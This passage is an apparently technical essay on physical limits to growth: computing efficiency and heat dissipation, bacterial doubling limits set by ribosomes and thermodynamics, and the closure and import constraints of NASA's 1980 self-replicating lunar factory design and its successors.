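| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |

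*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much more energy-efficient chips could become. It starts from 10¹³ operations per joule and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current type of chip could become about 200 times more efficient. Chips at the Landauer limit would be about three million times more efficient, if an operation on eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The paper calls this a rough ballpark, and it depends heavily on the number of bits erased. Starting from the lower figure of 10¹² would make the remaining room for improvement ten times larger.

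*Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports a far bigger gap, with current AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. It measures efficiency per token, a word or piece of a word that a language model produces. Each token takes around 10¹² operations, so much of the gap comes from the amount of arithmetic in the model, which better chips could not reduce. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target closer to current performance, 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, for hardware that goes beyond today's digital chips. The R200 already uses 40 femtojoules per operation at its peak, though only for very low-precision numbers.

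A three-million-fold improvement is between 21 and 22 doublings. Once chips had improved that much, an irreversible computer at room temperature could compute faster only by using more power.

### Planet-sized computers

A solid ball of processors that generates P watts per cubic metre must release all its heat through its surface. Its volume grows faster than its surface, so it has a largest possible radius,

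R = 3σT⁴/P,

where T is the highest temperature that it can stand. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg applied this formula to a machine that generates 100 watts per cubic centimetre. Even at 3,600 kelvins, where he takes ordinary matter to melt, its radius could not exceed 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the limit rises to two kilometres.

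Pipes can carry heat out of a larger machine, but they take up room that processors could have used. In Sandberg's model of a ball one kilometre in radius, processors at full speed could fill less than one percent of the volume. If they ran reversibly at 3 percent of full speed, each would give off a thousandth of the heat. They could then fill 86 percent of the volume, and the ball would compute more than five times as much. Radiator fins on the outside also help, but only until they start to face one another. Earley points out that all the heat has to cross the smallest convex surface that encloses the machine.

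Sandberg's 1999 review includes a design for a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A much larger diamond ball would crush itself under its own weight. The processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick, and connections between them fill nearly all of the interior. Zeus runs at 4 kelvins and can radiate 10¹⁰ watts, about as much as 80,000 of today's AI racks. That allows it to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second, so nearly all its logic must be reversible. Sandberg's second design, a swarm of solar collectors and processors around the Sun, uses about 17 times as much matter as Zeus but can erase 30 trillion times as many bits per second, because it has far more power and surface area.

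A signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre of Zeus to its surface. Its processors switch in about a picosecond, so each goes through tens of billions of cycles while the signal travels. Sandberg estimates that a signal crosses a human brain in roughly one of the brain's own cycles. A human-like mind run as software at normal human speed could span at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down, and a faster mind would have to be smaller. But delays do not reduce the total amount of computing, so a system with many separate calculations to do can keep adding matter however long its signals take.

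### A kilogram of processors with radiators

Suppose a kilogram of processors fills a one-litre ball in space, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and draws 100 watts per cubic centimetre, or 100 kilowatts in all. At 10¹² operations per joule, it performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. The chips must stay below 350 kelvins (77 °C), and a surface at that temperature radiates 851 watts per square metre. The ball's surface area is only 0.048 square metres, so on its own it could radiate 41 watts. At full power it would heat to about 2,460 kelvins, which is above silicon's melting point of 1,687 kelvins.

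The computer therefore needs 118 square metres of radiating surface. A flat panel of 59 square metres provides this if it radiates from both sides and stays edge-on to the Sun. At an assumed 5 kilograms per square metre, the panel weighs 294 kilograms. Solar collectors that convert 30 percent of the sunlight into electricity must cover 245 square metres, and at one kilogram per square metre they weigh 245 kilograms. The complete computer weighs 540 kilograms, and the processors make up 0.2 percent of that.

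A second kilogram of processors would add no output without another 539 kilograms of radiators and collectors. Chips that did twice as many operations per joule would double the output with no extra matter. A present-day 120-kilowatt rack weighs more than a tonne with its frame, cables and power supplies, while its radiators and collectors would weigh about 650 kilograms on the same assumptions. The radiators and collectors far outweigh the computing equipment once engineers have stripped it down to little more than its processors.

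Reversible processors would change the best division of the mass, assuming that their heat falls as the square of their speed. Their total output would then grow as the square root of the product of processor mass and available power. Because the power is proportional to the mass of radiators and collectors, output for a given total mass is greatest when half of it is processors. With the same 540 kilograms, 270 kilograms of reversible processors would run at about 4 percent of full speed on 50 kilowatts and do nearly twelve times as much computing as the single kilogram, assuming that they use the same power per kilogram at full speed as it does.

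In both designs, a computer that grows without changing its proportions needs matter in proportion to its power supply. If the irreversible machines multiplied around the Sun, they would use all its light once their total mass reached about 6 × 10²³ kilograms, a tenth of the Earth's mass. This estimate ignores the heat they would radiate onto one another. Beyond that point, extra processors would be useful only if they let the whole system run more slowly and waste less energy on each step.

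## The bacterium, the fastest replicator known

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, doubles in about 20 minutes in warm, well-aired broth. *Vibrio natriegens*, from salt marshes, takes about half as long. Viruses can multiply faster, but only because the cells they infect copy them.

Doubling times depend on food and light as much as on species.

| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
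| *Vibrio natriegens* | rich, salty broth at 37 °C | about 10 minutes |
| *Escherichia coli* | rich broth at 37 °C | about 20 minutes |
| Fastest cyanobacteria | about 40 °C, strong light, added carbon dioxide | about 2 hours |
| Fastest microalgae | warm water, strong light, added carbon dioxide | 2 to 3 hours |
| *Wolffia*, the fastest duckweed | nutrient solution, steady light | a little over a day |
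| Archaea that live on ammonia | varies with the environment | a day to several months |
| Bacteria in deep-sea crust | very little available energy | years |

Mehta and Kondev attribute this range to two limits. When energy is scarce, a microbe's doubling time is the time it takes to collect enough energy for a second cell, but when food is plentiful, it depends on the speed of the chemical reactions that build the cell. At the typical conversion energy of 10 megajoules per kilogram of dry cell, *E. coli* in broth uses about 5.8 kilowatts per kilogram for growth. A microbe that doubles once a year needs only 0.2 watts per kilogram.

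Broth provides ready-made components as well as energy. Mehta and Kondev estimate that a cell that makes its own amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, has a conversion energy of about 33 megajoules per kilogram. A cell that absorbs them from the broth needs a tenth as much. Broth therefore helps the bacterium in some of the same ways that the chemical bath helped Drexler's imaginary assemblers.

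Organisms that live on light have to build their molecules from carbon dioxide, water and minerals, and they soon shade one another. Dry algae contain about 20 megajoules of chemical energy per kilogram, so algae that double every two hours must store energy at 1.9 kilowatts per kilogram. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre. If the algae store 5 percent of it, a square metre of pond can keep only 26 grams growing at that rate. Above that mass, the pond gains the same mass each hour however many algae it holds.

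### Ribosomes that make ribosomes

Ribosomes make all of a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. *Transcription-translation machinery* (2021) reports that each ribosome contains more than 50 different proteins. A fast-growing cell therefore uses much of its resources to make more ribosomes.

Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, looked for the slowest step in the growth of *E. coli*. They combined measurements of about 4,000 proteins at 36 growth rates, and estimated how many copies of each important enzyme a cell needs in order to double on time. For most steps, a cell can overcome a slow enzyme by making more of it. For example, one enzyme used in building membranes performs only about one reaction per second, so a cell that divides every 5,000 seconds needs about 4,000 copies. Making ten times as many would add about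 one percent to the cell's total number of proteins.

Extra ribosomes do not help in the same way, because the cell must copy them too. Belliveau and colleagues calculate the resulting limit as follows.

1. The proteins of one ribosome contain about L = 7,500 amino acids.
2. A working ribosome joins about r = 15 amino acids per second, so it takes L/r = 500 seconds to make as much protein as it contains.
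3. Let φ be the share of the cell's protein that is in ribosomes, and f the fraction of ribosomes at work. The cell's protein then grows at the rate λ = rφf/L.
4. The fastest conceivable cell has φ = 1 and f = 1. All its protein is in ribosomes, and they never stop working.

The growth rate of that cell is r/L, or 0.002 per second. This has the same form as the energy limit p/e, with amino acids in place of joules. Belliveau and colleagues give the limit as a doubling time of about seven minutes, but their equation, with 15 amino acids per second, gives 0.693 × 500 seconds, or 5.8 minutes. Many ribosomes help make each new one, and the new ones start work at different times, so the population doubles faster than one ribosome could copy itself alone.

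Real cells also need proteins for absorbing food, releasing energy and building walls. The highest measured speed of an *E. coli* ribosome is 17 amino acids per second. At that speed, a cell that doubles every 20 minutes needs about a quarter of its protein to be in working ribosomes. *V. natriegens* needs about half, if its ribosomes are no faster. It could therefore at most halve its doubling time without faster or smaller ribosomes.

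Mehta and Kondev tried to derive the speed of a ribosome from basic physics. Amino acids in a cell collide with their target about two billion times a second, but only a tiny fraction of collisions have enough energy to form a bond. With an energy barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, their formula gives a minimum doubling time of 480 seconds, close to the measured time. At 0.4 electronvolts it gives 10 seconds, and at 1 electronvolt about 3,000 years. The formula is too sensitive to the barrier to predict a speed limit, but it shows how much a better catalyst could shorten the doubling time.

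Proteins make up only a third of a ribosome's mass. The rest is RNA, which enzymes copy from the cell's DNA. Each set of ribosomal RNA genes produces enough RNA for about one ribosome per second, and *E. coli* has seven sets per chromosome. Belliveau and colleagues find that these genes work close to their maximum rate when the cell doubles in less than about 40 minutes, and that RNA production limits growth at the fastest rates. That may be why *E. coli* rarely doubles in less than 20 minutes even in ideal conditions.

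The new ribosome's parts must also fold and fit together before it can work. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) estimates that this takes about six minutes, three times the usual estimate, in cells that double every 21 minutes. Existing ribosomes start on the next batch of proteins during this time, so the cell grows faster than it would if each round had to end before the next began. Because of the assembly delay, 18 percent of all ribosomes, complete or under way, are unfinished at that growth rate.

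### Why copying DNA does not set the pace

The main DNA-copying enzyme in *E. coli* works at about 1,000 base pairs per second. Two of them start at the same point on the circular chromosome and travel in opposite directions, so they need about 40 minutes to copy its roughly five million base pairs. The cell can still divide every 20 minutes, because it starts a new round of copying before the last one has finished.

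According to Belliveau and colleagues, about 70 minutes pass between the start of a round of DNA copying and the division that separates the two copies. At a 20-minute doubling time, a cell therefore starts copying the DNA for a division three or four generations ahead. Rapidly growing cells have as many as 10 to 12 copying sites active at once. These overlapping rounds also multiply the genes near the point where copying starts, including most of the ribosomal RNA genes. An average cell has about 11 copies of that region, and about 80 sets of ribosomal RNA genes instead of seven.

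A slow process does not limit growth if the cell can run many rounds of it at once without devoting much of its mass to the equipment. DNA copying needs only about ten enzymes at a time. The genome is small, and its 10⁷ bits are far from any physical limit on storage.

Energy supply doesn't limit growth in rich broth either. *E. coli* uses about five billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, to make the proteins for one new cell. Belliveau and colleagues calculate that the cell's membrane has room for enough machinery to make ATP roughly ten times as fast as the cell needs it. Sugar transporters take up only about one percent of the membrane.

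### England's lower bound on heat

England derived his lower bound on the heat that a replicator must release by comparing cell division with its reverse, in which one of two cells turns back into the food it came from. The reverse is fantastically unlikely, but its probability isn't zero. For any change from one observable condition to another, he showed that

Q/(kT) + ΔS ≥ ln(P₁/P₂),

where Q is the average heat released, k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and ΔS the change in entropy, in units of k, of the cells and their broth. P₁ is the probability of the change and P₂ that of its reverse. The less reversible the change, the more entropy it must produce.

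To estimate P₂ for *E. coli*, England assumed that a cell is less likely to turn back into food than to have water break all its peptide bonds, the links between amino acids. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years on average. In one division, the cell actually releases 220 kT of heat per peptide bond. In a 2012 preprint, England estimated the minimum at about 75 kT per bond and concluded that the bacterium releases less than three times the heat it must. In the 2013 version, published in the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, he allowed for the new bonds that a cell keeps forming before it starts to fall apart. This lowered the minimum to 42 kT per bond, so the bacterium releases up to about six times as much heat as it must.

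England also wrote the bound for a population in which each replicator copies itself at a rate g and turns back into its ingredients at a rate δ:

total entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ).

He applied this bound to an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and whose bonds have a half-life of about four years. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA bonds last tens of millions of years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories. By this reasoning, DNA could not copy itself at the same speed using the same reaction, and fragile replicators have an advantage over durable ones.

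### Kolchinsky's objection

Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality but not the version with growth and decay rates. Suppose a molecule X copies itself from an ingredient A:

X + A → 2X.

The exact reverse needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the population, whereas England's decay rate δ is a fixed chance that each replicator will decay on its own. X could also turn back into A without meeting another X, but thermodynamics requires the ratio of forward to backward flow to be the same by both routes. If most X molecules disappeared this way, most new ones would also have to form from A alone rather than by copying, so they would not be replicators.

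Most real replicators break down into waste rather than back into their original ingredients, a separate process whose speed has no fixed link to the heat released in copying. England assumed that breakdown into waste is always the faster of the two. Kolchinsky points out that this can be false even for RNA. Water takes years to break RNA's bonds, but the reverse of the copying reaction can remove a unit in about a minute if one of the reaction's by-products is abundant.

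The bound barely constrains bacteria when it is calculated from the rate at which cells actually die. About one *E. coli* cell in 2,000 dies per generation, which gives a minimum entropy production of only 7.6, in units of *k*. Using a single ATP molecule releases more energy than that minimum requires. The actual entropy production is about 3.3 × 10¹¹, more than 40 billion times the minimum.

England's general inequality survives this criticism. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived the underlying relation from different assumptions, and Kolchinsky also derives the inequality. The claim that *E. coli* comes within a factor of six of the minimum is weaker, because it depends on an untestable guess about which of two extremely unlikely events is less likely. The bound that uses growth and decay rates does not hold as a general law of replication. *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for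 Darwinian replicators* (Piñero and Solé, 2018) used that kind of bound to compare three classes of replicator, whose growth is proportional to the population, its square or its square root. In its model every replicator decays back into raw material at a fixed rate, so the objection applies directly to it.

Even if England's estimate for *E. coli* is right, it hardly limits speed. Halving the division time from 20 minutes to 10 would raise the minimum heat he calculated by only a few percent, because the time enters mainly through a logarithm. MIT News reported that his finding suggests bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law, though England expected the slowest reactions in the cell to be far more restrictive. For a growing population, the heat that cells actually release matters more than the theoretical minimum.

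### From one cell to the mass of the Earth

An *E. coli* cell weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, of which about 30 percent is dry matter. Its descendants would match the mass of the Earth after 132 doublings, which would take 44 hours at 20 minutes each. After 24 hours they would weigh about 4,700 tonnes. The estimates below show how much sooner they would reach a limit on their growth.

| Limit reached | Doublings from one cell | Time |
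|---|---|---|
| Oxygen no longer reaches the centre of a ball of cells | 18 | 6 hours |
| Cells use up the oxygen dissolved in a litre of broth | 36 | 12 hours |
| Cells use up 10 grams of sugar in a litre of aired broth | 44 | 15 hours |
| Heat exceeds what the Earth's surface can radiate at 37 °C | 98 | 33 hours |
| Cells use up the phosphate in all the oceans | 103 | 34 hours |
| Mass of the Earth | 132 | 44 hours |

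**Diffusion.** The cells in a colony depend on oxygen and food that drift in from outside. If a flat layer of cells uses q moles of oxygen per cubic metre per second, and the concentration at its surface is C, oxygen penetrates to a depth of

√(2DC/q),

where D is the diffusion constant, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. England notes that *E. coli* uses roughly one oxygen molecule for each amino acid in the new cell, or 1.6 billion per division. For tightly packed cells that double every 20 minutes, q is about 1.5. Warm water in contact with air holds 0.21 moles of oxygen per cubic metre, so oxygen reaches only 23 micrometres into the layer, or about two dozen cells deep. For a ball of cells, the factor 2 in the formula becomes 6. Its centre runs out of oxygen when the ball is 40 micrometres in radius and contains about 270,000 cells. Sugar at 10 grams per litre would penetrate several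 times further than oxygen, but still only about 0.2 millimetres.

Once a colony is thicker than 23 micrometres, only an outer layer of that thickness can grow at full speed. If this layer doubles every 20 minutes, it adds about 48 micrometres of new cells per hour, or 0.4 metres a year. Even with unlimited food and air at its surface, the colony would need about 15 million years to grow as thick as the Earth's radius.

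**Oxygen and nutrients.** Stirring keeps cells apart and brings them fresh broth, but a sealed litre of broth contains only enough dissolved oxygen for about 80 billion new cells. *E. coli* can continue without oxygen by fermenting sugar, though more slowly. With a good air supply, growth continues until the sugar runs out. If half of the 10 grams becomes dry cell matter, that happens at about 17 trillion cells. A thousand litres would allow only ten more doublings, which would take another three hours and 20 minutes.

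Scarce elements would stop the bacteria even if they had unlimited sugar. Phosphorus makes up about 3 percent of an *E. coli* cell's dry mass. The oceans contain roughly 10¹⁴ kilograms of it as dissolved phosphate, enough for about 10¹⁶ kilograms of living bacteria, or two billionths of the Earth's mass. Bacteria that run out of food need not die. Mehta and Kondev report that a dormant cell can survive on about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, nearly 10,000 times less than a fast-growing cell gives off as heat.

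England's figure of 220 kT of heat per bond comes to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules per division, or about 1.5 megajoules for each kilogram of new cells. At a 20-minute doubling time, a kilogram of living bacteria gives off nearly 900 watts. A dense mass of them, if it could get enough food and oxygen, would warm by one degree every five seconds and soon become hot enough to kill the cells. Bacteria spread over the whole planet would produce more heat than its surface could radiate at 37 °C once they weighed 3 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, about a twenty-billionth of the Earth's mass. This calculation leaves out sunlight, which would lower that limit.

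In the laboratory, one cell in 2,000 dies per generation, which barely slows growth. Outside the laboratory, viruses and single-celled grazers kill bacteria about as fast as the bacteria divide, so the population stays roughly constant. Predators can also multiply faster than their prey. A virus that releases 100 copies 25 minutes after infecting a cell doubles in number about every four minutes for as long as it keeps finding new hosts.

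### What a machine could copy from biology

Engineers could copy the way cells organise their work without using proteins or water. A replicator can start new copies before earlier ones are finished, install more of whichever machine is slowest, and shut down almost completely when supplies run out.

The ribosome's output would be much harder to match. In 500 seconds it makes as much protein as it contains, which is a third of its mass. At the same rate for its mass, a ten-tonne machine tool would have to make nearly seven kilograms of finished machinery every second. Because ribosomes are small, their materials have to travel less than a micrometre and arrive by diffusion in a fraction of a second. Diffusion time rises with the square of the distance, so a larger machine needs pumps, pipes or vehicles, and has to copy those as well.

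A machine on bare rock would also lack the broth in which *E. coli* doubles every 20 minutes, which supplies food that other organisms have already made. The bacterium also has oxygen to burn that food. A machine that ate living matter could use the same kind of food, but a factory that started from ore would have to make its own materials and find another source of power. *E. coli* gets 5.8 kilowatts per kilogram from its food, which is 14 times what solar collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre would produce in space at 30 percent efficiency.

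Cyanobacteria are a better model for such a machine, since they grow on light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. They show that a replicator can double in about two hours without ready-made food. But they live in water, which brings them minerals and carries away their heat. They also contain little or none of the bulk metal, glass and silicon that a factory would have to copy.

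## A self-replicating factory on the Moon

A self-replicating factory on the Moon would have to copy itself from rock and sunlight, without water or air. In 1979 a NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tonnes of solar cells there from 100 tonnes of landed equipment. As Freitas and Merkle recount, the group estimated that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years and a self-copying one less than 20. In 1980 NASA held a ten-week summer study on space automation. Its leaders meant to avoid full self-replication, but Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, insisted on it, and four participants formed a separate team to study it. Their work, published in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), was the first detailed engineering design for a self-copying factory.

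### The 100-tonne seed

The factory starts as a "seed" that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across and grows outwards. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig soil from a pit around the edge, and a chemical plant extracts the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast the parts, cut them with lasers and assemble them. A canopy of solar cells, three or four metres above the ground, covers the whole disc.

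| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | supplies the rest |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

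The team picked a mass of 100 tonnes and a replication time of one year as trial values, then estimated what machinery could make 100 tonnes of copies in that time. The estimates are consistent with the trial mass, but they are crude, and NASA presented the design mainly as a proof of principle. The largest uncertainty is in the chemical plant, which uses at least 80 percent of the power.

The team settled on 1.7 megawatts for its nominal design, which the canopy could roughly supply. A flat disc of this size, with the 15 percent efficient cells the team assumed for a second lunar factory, would produce 2.3 megawatts at noon and average about 1.5 over the lunar day. Meeting the highest power estimate would require a canopy nearly eight times as large.

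### How soon it would cover the Moon

The one-year replication time refers to a working year, which takes two calendar years in NASA's growth table, presumably because the solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night. The first working year is spent on unpacking and paving. After that, the number of factories doubles every two calendar years and reaches 524,288 in the fortieth calendar year.

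A second column in the table assumes that all the factories work together on each new one, so N factories finish the next in 1/N of a working year. The total then grows by a factor of e per working year and doubles every 1.4 calendar years. After ten working years, this column has 12,367 factories, compared with 512 in the first. The formula behind it allows only half a year for the first copy, so its figures come one working year too early. The report's often-repeated claim that output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten years comes from this column. Those are working years, equal to twenty calendar years.

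The factory runs at 1.7 megawatts for a working year to make 100 tonnes, so its conversion energy is about 540 megajoules per kilogram. The range of power estimates gives values from 150 to 3,600 megajoules per kilogram. Even the lowest is well above the 10 megajoules per kilogram typical of bacteria.

NASA calculated that about three billion seeds would cover the Moon. Reaching that number would take between 31 and 32 doublings, or some 65 years including the set-up, and about 47 years if the factories cooperated perfectly. Together they would then weigh 3 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, four billionths of the Moon's mass. Their canopies would catch all the sunlight that reaches the Moon, so growth could only be linear from then on. At 15 percent efficiency and 540 megajoules per kilogram, converting the rest of the Moon would take roughly 650 million years.

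### Getting every element from lunar soil

These growth figures assume that the factory makes all its own parts, which requires complete closure. The first requirement is that the soil contains every element the factory needs. NASA measured this with an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of new machinery:

R = O/(E·I),

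where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which NASA took to be 93 percent.

Soil from the Moon's dark plains is 6.8 percent aluminium, so a factory that was half aluminium would have an R of about 8 for that element. The same soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so a factory that was 1 percent copper would have an R of about 750 for copper. A factory that extracts all its elements from the same soil must process enough to supply the scarcest one, so the highest R applies to the whole factory.

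The team calculated R for three lists of elements. A factory with the same composition as American industrial output, which contains 84 elements, would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. A factory built from a simpler list of 28 elements would need 1,631 kilograms, and the lunar factory, which used only 18, would need 45. Its designers avoided scarce elements where they could, for example by making electrical wire from aluminium and insulating it with spun basalt.

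In all three cases, producing 90 percent of the mass took only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Including the last 10 percent multiplied the amount of soil needed by between ten and a thousand. Soil is plentiful, though. At an R of 45, one seed needs 4,500 tonnes, which is about the top 25 centimetres of the ground the seed covers.

Processing that much soil in a year is harder. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a rival lunar design and cites an estimate that a chemical plant could process at least 40 times its own mass each year. At that rate, the NASA factory would need a plant of about 112 tonnes, which is heavier than the entire seed. At an R of 14, the plant would weigh 35 tonnes, well within NASA's range. Full closure within one working year therefore requires a plant that can process more than 40 times its own mass each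 year.

The rival design has a similar problem. Its installation weighs 37 tonnes, and its machine shop is meant to copy the main equipment in 90 days. In that time its 6-tonne chemical plant produces 8 tonnes of aluminium, 3 of iron and 12 of silicon. At that rate, copying all 37 tonnes from those materials would take at least 145 days.

### Making every part

A factory with all the right elements must still turn them into parts. Each machine that engineers add to make a missing part has parts of its own, some of which may need yet more machines. Suppose each kind of part requires, on average, m new kinds. A design that starts with N kinds ends up with

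N(1 + m + m² + …) = N/(1 − m)

kinds, provided m is less than one. A thousand kinds grow to 2,000 if m is 0.5 and to 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is one or more, the list never ends.

Georg von Tiesenhausen, one of the four team members, argued with his colleague Wesley Darbro that the list of machines needed must end. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and a finite number of operations can make those parts, so a finite set of machines is enough. The world's industry is already such a set. The argument does not show whether the set could weigh 100 tonnes, and NASA conceded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

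*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, explains why the team could not prove parts closure. Engineers would have to list every screw, spring and gear in the seed and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year, which would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. The team guessed that an average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, which would give the seed about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. A casting robot would need to make a mould every 30 seconds. Plaster casting, laser machining, depositing metal vapour and drawing fibres would produce most parts.

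The design left computer chips to a separate plant. The appendix gives the plant's mass as 7,000 kilograms, while the main report lists 3,000. The lower mass estimate for the seed includes neither figure and allows only 137 kilograms for the whole fabrication sector. Chips weigh very little, but the equipment that makes them needs extremely pure materials, precise optics and measuring instruments. A factory with full closure would have to produce all of these too.

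Bearings and precision instruments are difficult to make for a related reason. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, but a good ball bearing must be accurate to micrometres. The laser would have to refine the cast parts to that accuracy, and another instrument would have to check the result.

NASA used the word "vitamins" for parts that a factory needs in small amounts but cannot make itself. The report's figure of 90 to 96 percent closure, with the rest coming from Earth, is from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. The team never calculated an overall closure for its own design, but recommended importing 5 to 10 percent if that proved cheaper than making everything on the Moon.

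### What imports do to growth

Let C be the closure, so that 1 − C of each new machine's mass must come from Earth. A 100-tonne factory that doubles every year builds 100 tonnes of machinery in the first year. With 96 percent closure it needs 4 tonnes of imports. The requirement doubles along with the factory, and after n doublings the imports for the next year are

(1 − C) × 100 × 2ⁿ tonnes.

After twenty doublings, the factory weighs 105 million tonnes and needs 4.2 million tonnes of "vitamins", the parts it must import from Earth, in the next year. NASA estimated that four Apollo missions could land roughly 100 tonnes, so delivering these parts would take about 170,000 such missions.

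If the factory imports a fixed J tonnes a year, its growth becomes linear once it is big enough to use the whole shipment. It then grows by J/(1 − C) tonnes a year. The table shows when growth becomes linear with imports of 1,000 tonnes a year.

| Closure | Imports in first year (tonnes) | Yearly imports after 20 doublings (tonnes) | Doublings before 1,000 tonnes a year is too little |
|---|---|---|---|
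| 70% | 30 | 31 million | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 million | 7 |
| 96% | 4 | 4.2 million | 8 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 million | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 17 |

Cutting the import share by a factor of ten allows only 3.3 more doublings. At 96 percent closure, the factory reaches about 25,000 tonnes in eight years and then adds 25,000 tonnes a year. After twenty years it weighs about 325,000 tonnes, a third of one percent of what it would weigh if it had kept doubling.

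A factory could keep doubling on a fixed annual shipment only if it halved its import share with each doubling. To double twenty times on 4 tonnes a year, it would have to raise its closure from 96 percent to 99.999996 percent, and it would soon have to make its own chips and bearings.

### Wear and retirement

Worn-out machines also need imported parts. Suppose a fraction μ of the machinery fails each year and its replacement needs the same share of imports as a new machine. With fixed imports, the factory's mass M then changes at the rate

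dM/dt = J/(1 − C) − μM,

which falls to zero when M reaches J/[(1 − C)μ]. With 1,000 tonnes of imports a year, 96 percent closure and machines that last ten years on average, the factory stops growing at 250,000 tonnes, because by then the whole shipment goes on repairs. If the imported parts last only two years, the limit is 50,000 tonnes.

Wear can prevent growth even with full closure. A factory that would double every two years without wear has a growth rate of 0.35 per year. If its machines last less than 2.9 years on average, they fail faster than the factory can replace them. Lunar dust is abrasive, so lasting that long is a serious requirement for mining robots that work in it all day.

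Machines may also stop copying themselves after a fixed number of copies, through age or because their owners want them to make something else. If each machine makes one copy per cycle and retires after h copies, the new machines in any cycle are the children of those built in the previous h cycles. The population eventually grows by a factor x per cycle, where

1 = 1/x + 1/x² + … + 1/xʰ.

For h = 1 the solution is x = 1, and the population, including retired machines, grows only linearly because each machine makes one copy and then retires. For h = 2, x is 1.618 and the population doubles every 1.44 cycles. The doubling time is 1.14 cycles for h = 3, and for h = 10 it is less than 0.1% longer than one cycle. Wearing out therefore slows growth only a little if each machine makes several copies first.

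The timing of the copies matters more. In one of NASA's plans, each factory builds three copies, one after another, and then switches to other products. After nine cycles there are 326 factories, compared with 512 if none had stopped copying. In another plan, each factory builds its three copies at the same time, so all of them start work late, and after nine cycles there are only 40 factories.

### Later designs

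Freitas and Merkle report that NASA's new leadership, which took over in 1981, declined to fund the project. Engineers have since proposed smaller seeds that begin with low closure. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), the planetary scientist Philip Metzger proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about twenty years. People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely. Those machines could not copy themselves fully, but each generation would make more of its own parts, until the industry needed nothing from Earth. In the basic case, it would end with 60 humanoid robots and 156 tonnes of equipment, which is 13 times the landed mass, or fewer than four doublings in two decades. Assuming faster growth, it would reach 40,000 tonnes.

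This plan addresses the import problem by lowering the import share while the industry is still small. Its success depends on the machines becoming able to make the difficult parts on schedule, and the NASA team had no detailed design for those parts.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the space engineer Alex Ellery argues that a replicator could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials instead of relying on solar power. The reactors would be modelled on the Magnox reactors that Britain built in the 1950s and 1960s. A reactor would work through the lunar night, which could cut the NASA factory's doubling time from two calendar years to one. The NASA team considered nuclear power for its second design but rejected it because a reactor would be too heavy and too hard to copy. Fuel would also be hard to obtain unless the replicator found richer deposits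 than the soil in NASA's table, which contains 0.8 parts per million of uranium. Extracting one tonne of uranium from that soil would require 1.3 million tonnes of it, about 300 times what the whole solar-powered seed needs.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a probe for partial rather than full closure. It weighs less than 100 kilograms, prints most of its structure from asteroid material and carries its microchips from Earth. They estimate that it could copy 70 percent of its mass. The smallest printers for metal parts weigh under 20 kilograms, but printers that can make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100, so including one would more than double the mass to be copied.

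At 70 percent closure, a 100-kilogram probe uses 30 kilograms of imported parts for each copy. Twelve copies need 360 kilograms, more than three times the probe's mass, and copying stops when the stock runs out. Borgue and Hein still expect such probes to be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen. They also judged that the AI of 2020 could not run a large replicating factory. AI has since advanced a great deal, which makes remote control less necessary but does not reduce the mass of a chip plant.

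Recent planning for the Moon and Mars is more cautious about closure. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) considers it credible that engineers could build an off-Earth production system for a limited range of products within the next few decades, but an industrial network that runs unattended would also have to renew its precision equipment. The paper's benchmark set of production equipment draws 64 kilowatts and makes 24.5 tonnes a year, for a conversion energy of 58 megajoules per kilogram. If a fifth of the output fails inspection, this rises to 72. These figures cover only the equipment in the set, so they are not comparable with the 540 megajoules per kilogram for NASA's entire factory.

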